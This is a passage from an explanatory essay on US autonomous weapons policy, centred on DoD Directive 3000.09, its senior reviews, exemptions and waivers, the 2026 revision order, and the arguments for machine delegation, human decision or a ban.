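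Confidence scores are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several ways of measuring uncertainty on data that differed increasingly from the models' training data. Every method became less reliable as the difference grew, though combining several models helped. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions that had no good answer. Extra training in reasoning made the models 24 percent worse, on average, at declining to answer. Newer models may do better, but a model that solves problems well may still fail to recognise which ones it should pass on.

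Armed forces could test software on the files of old strikes, as they could test officers, provided the files came from places new to the software. The important figure would be how many misidentified civilians it failed to refer to a human, because its overall accuracy could be high even if it missed most of them.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

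Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces use them. Both groups include the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, but the directive requiring these reviews sets no maximum error rate or number of civilian deaths. Like the rules for sensitive targets, it specifies who must approve and leaves much of the decision to their judgment.

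These officials approve a type of weapon for certain uses, but a commander still authorises its use in an operation. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the environment requires a new review. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. A law listed by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon tells the public less. It would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

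Under the directive's own referral rule, a weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. The rule would apply to a drone that strayed out of its zone, but it might not apply to one that attacked the plumbers inside the zone after classifying them as targets with high confidence.

Software that recommends targets can be exempt from the senior review. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software finds, identifies and ranks them first. An officer who had 24 seconds for each of 1,200 recommendations would still count as selecting the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software chain as a weapon system. The software would then be subject to the review, and reviewers could ask how many recommendations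 each officer had to judge.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This appears to conflict with the directive's text, which covers weapons that can attack without an operator once activated. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The directive refers to human judgement rather than a human in the loop, and a commander can exercise that judgement by authorising force before anyone launches the weapon.

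American policy has been unsettled in 2026. In January Hegseth issued a memo on adopting AI faster, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that the memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, reported that in April the Pentagon approved changes to its targeting doctrine that cover "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year.

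The deadline passed in early September. As of early December, no updated text appears to be public, so outsiders must rely on the 2023 version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened human judgement (Gallego (2026)). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent (2026)). The command will build up uncrewed forces, but this does not determine how much authority machines will have, because a person can fly an uncrewed drone and approve each of its attacks.

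Allied policies are no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's standard as "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### Limits, a human decision or a ban

The case for delegation under limits is strongest when a missile is seconds away from a ship. Waiting for a person to approve the shot could kill the whole crew, and shooting down the missile would probably not kill civilians. Supporters also expect an enemy such as China to cut communications, so a drone could not receive approval from a person. That argument is weaker when the target is a building in a town, because the drone could return without attacking. Tollast and colleagues expect a large war to push most decisions down to middle-ranking or junior officers anyway, so without a machine, the decision may realistically fall to a tired captain rather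 than a general.

Others want a person to decide on every strike. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". She wrote parts of a Senate defence bill that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". As of June 2026, the bill did not explain what that judgement would involve, so an approval that took 24 seconds might comply. A stricter law could limit how many strikes one officer may approve in a shift, or require the officer to examine the evidence as well as the summary.

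Human Rights Watch (2023) wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and objects that officials can waive the American review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban. A ban would not depend on each commander's restraint or on secret tests. However, its supporters still have to address the possibility that a more accurate machine might have spared some civilians, and explain how inspectors would tell a banned weapon from a permitted one when the difference may be in the software.

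A company can also try to set limits. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Pentagon now wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use". CNN notes that the law places no explicit limit on where AI may be used in targeting. That phrase therefore leaves most of the choice to the government.

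The objections to giving machines authority over strikes have different foundations:

| Objection | What it rests on | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write down how many deaths are excessive | Codifiability | A correct code, or a machine that judges well without one |
| The machine will mistake civilians for fighters | Competence | Good results in realistic tests |
| Nobody will answer for the deaths | Accountability | A named commander who understood the machine and could control its use |
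| Only a public official may decide to kill | Standing | An argument that the official decides through the machine |
| The people at risk are entitled to have someone consider their case | Standing | A person who has the time to do so |

Using machines only where no civilians are present would largely avoid the objection that the judgment can't be codified, because there would be no civilian deaths to weigh against the military advantage. The machine would still have to identify the target correctly. Even perfect rules would not answer the objections about standing and accountability, but those objections give little reason to stop software from estimating harm or searching a no-strike list.

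Accountability may be the easier of these two to satisfy. The June memorandum keeps commanders responsible for the use of AI, and Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it places accountability in the chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But a commander can fairly be held responsible for a machine's errors only after learning how often and where it fails. A commander who lacks that knowledge has the same excuse as a general who relied on an inaccurate file.

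Whether an official can make a strike decision through a machine depends on how much the official has already decided. Directive 3000.09 counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. Sending a weapon against the formation is much like firing an ordinary missile, because the commander has chosen what to attack. If the commander instead lets the weapon attack any tank of that model, the commander has approved a rule that the machine will apply to vehicles no person has yet seen.
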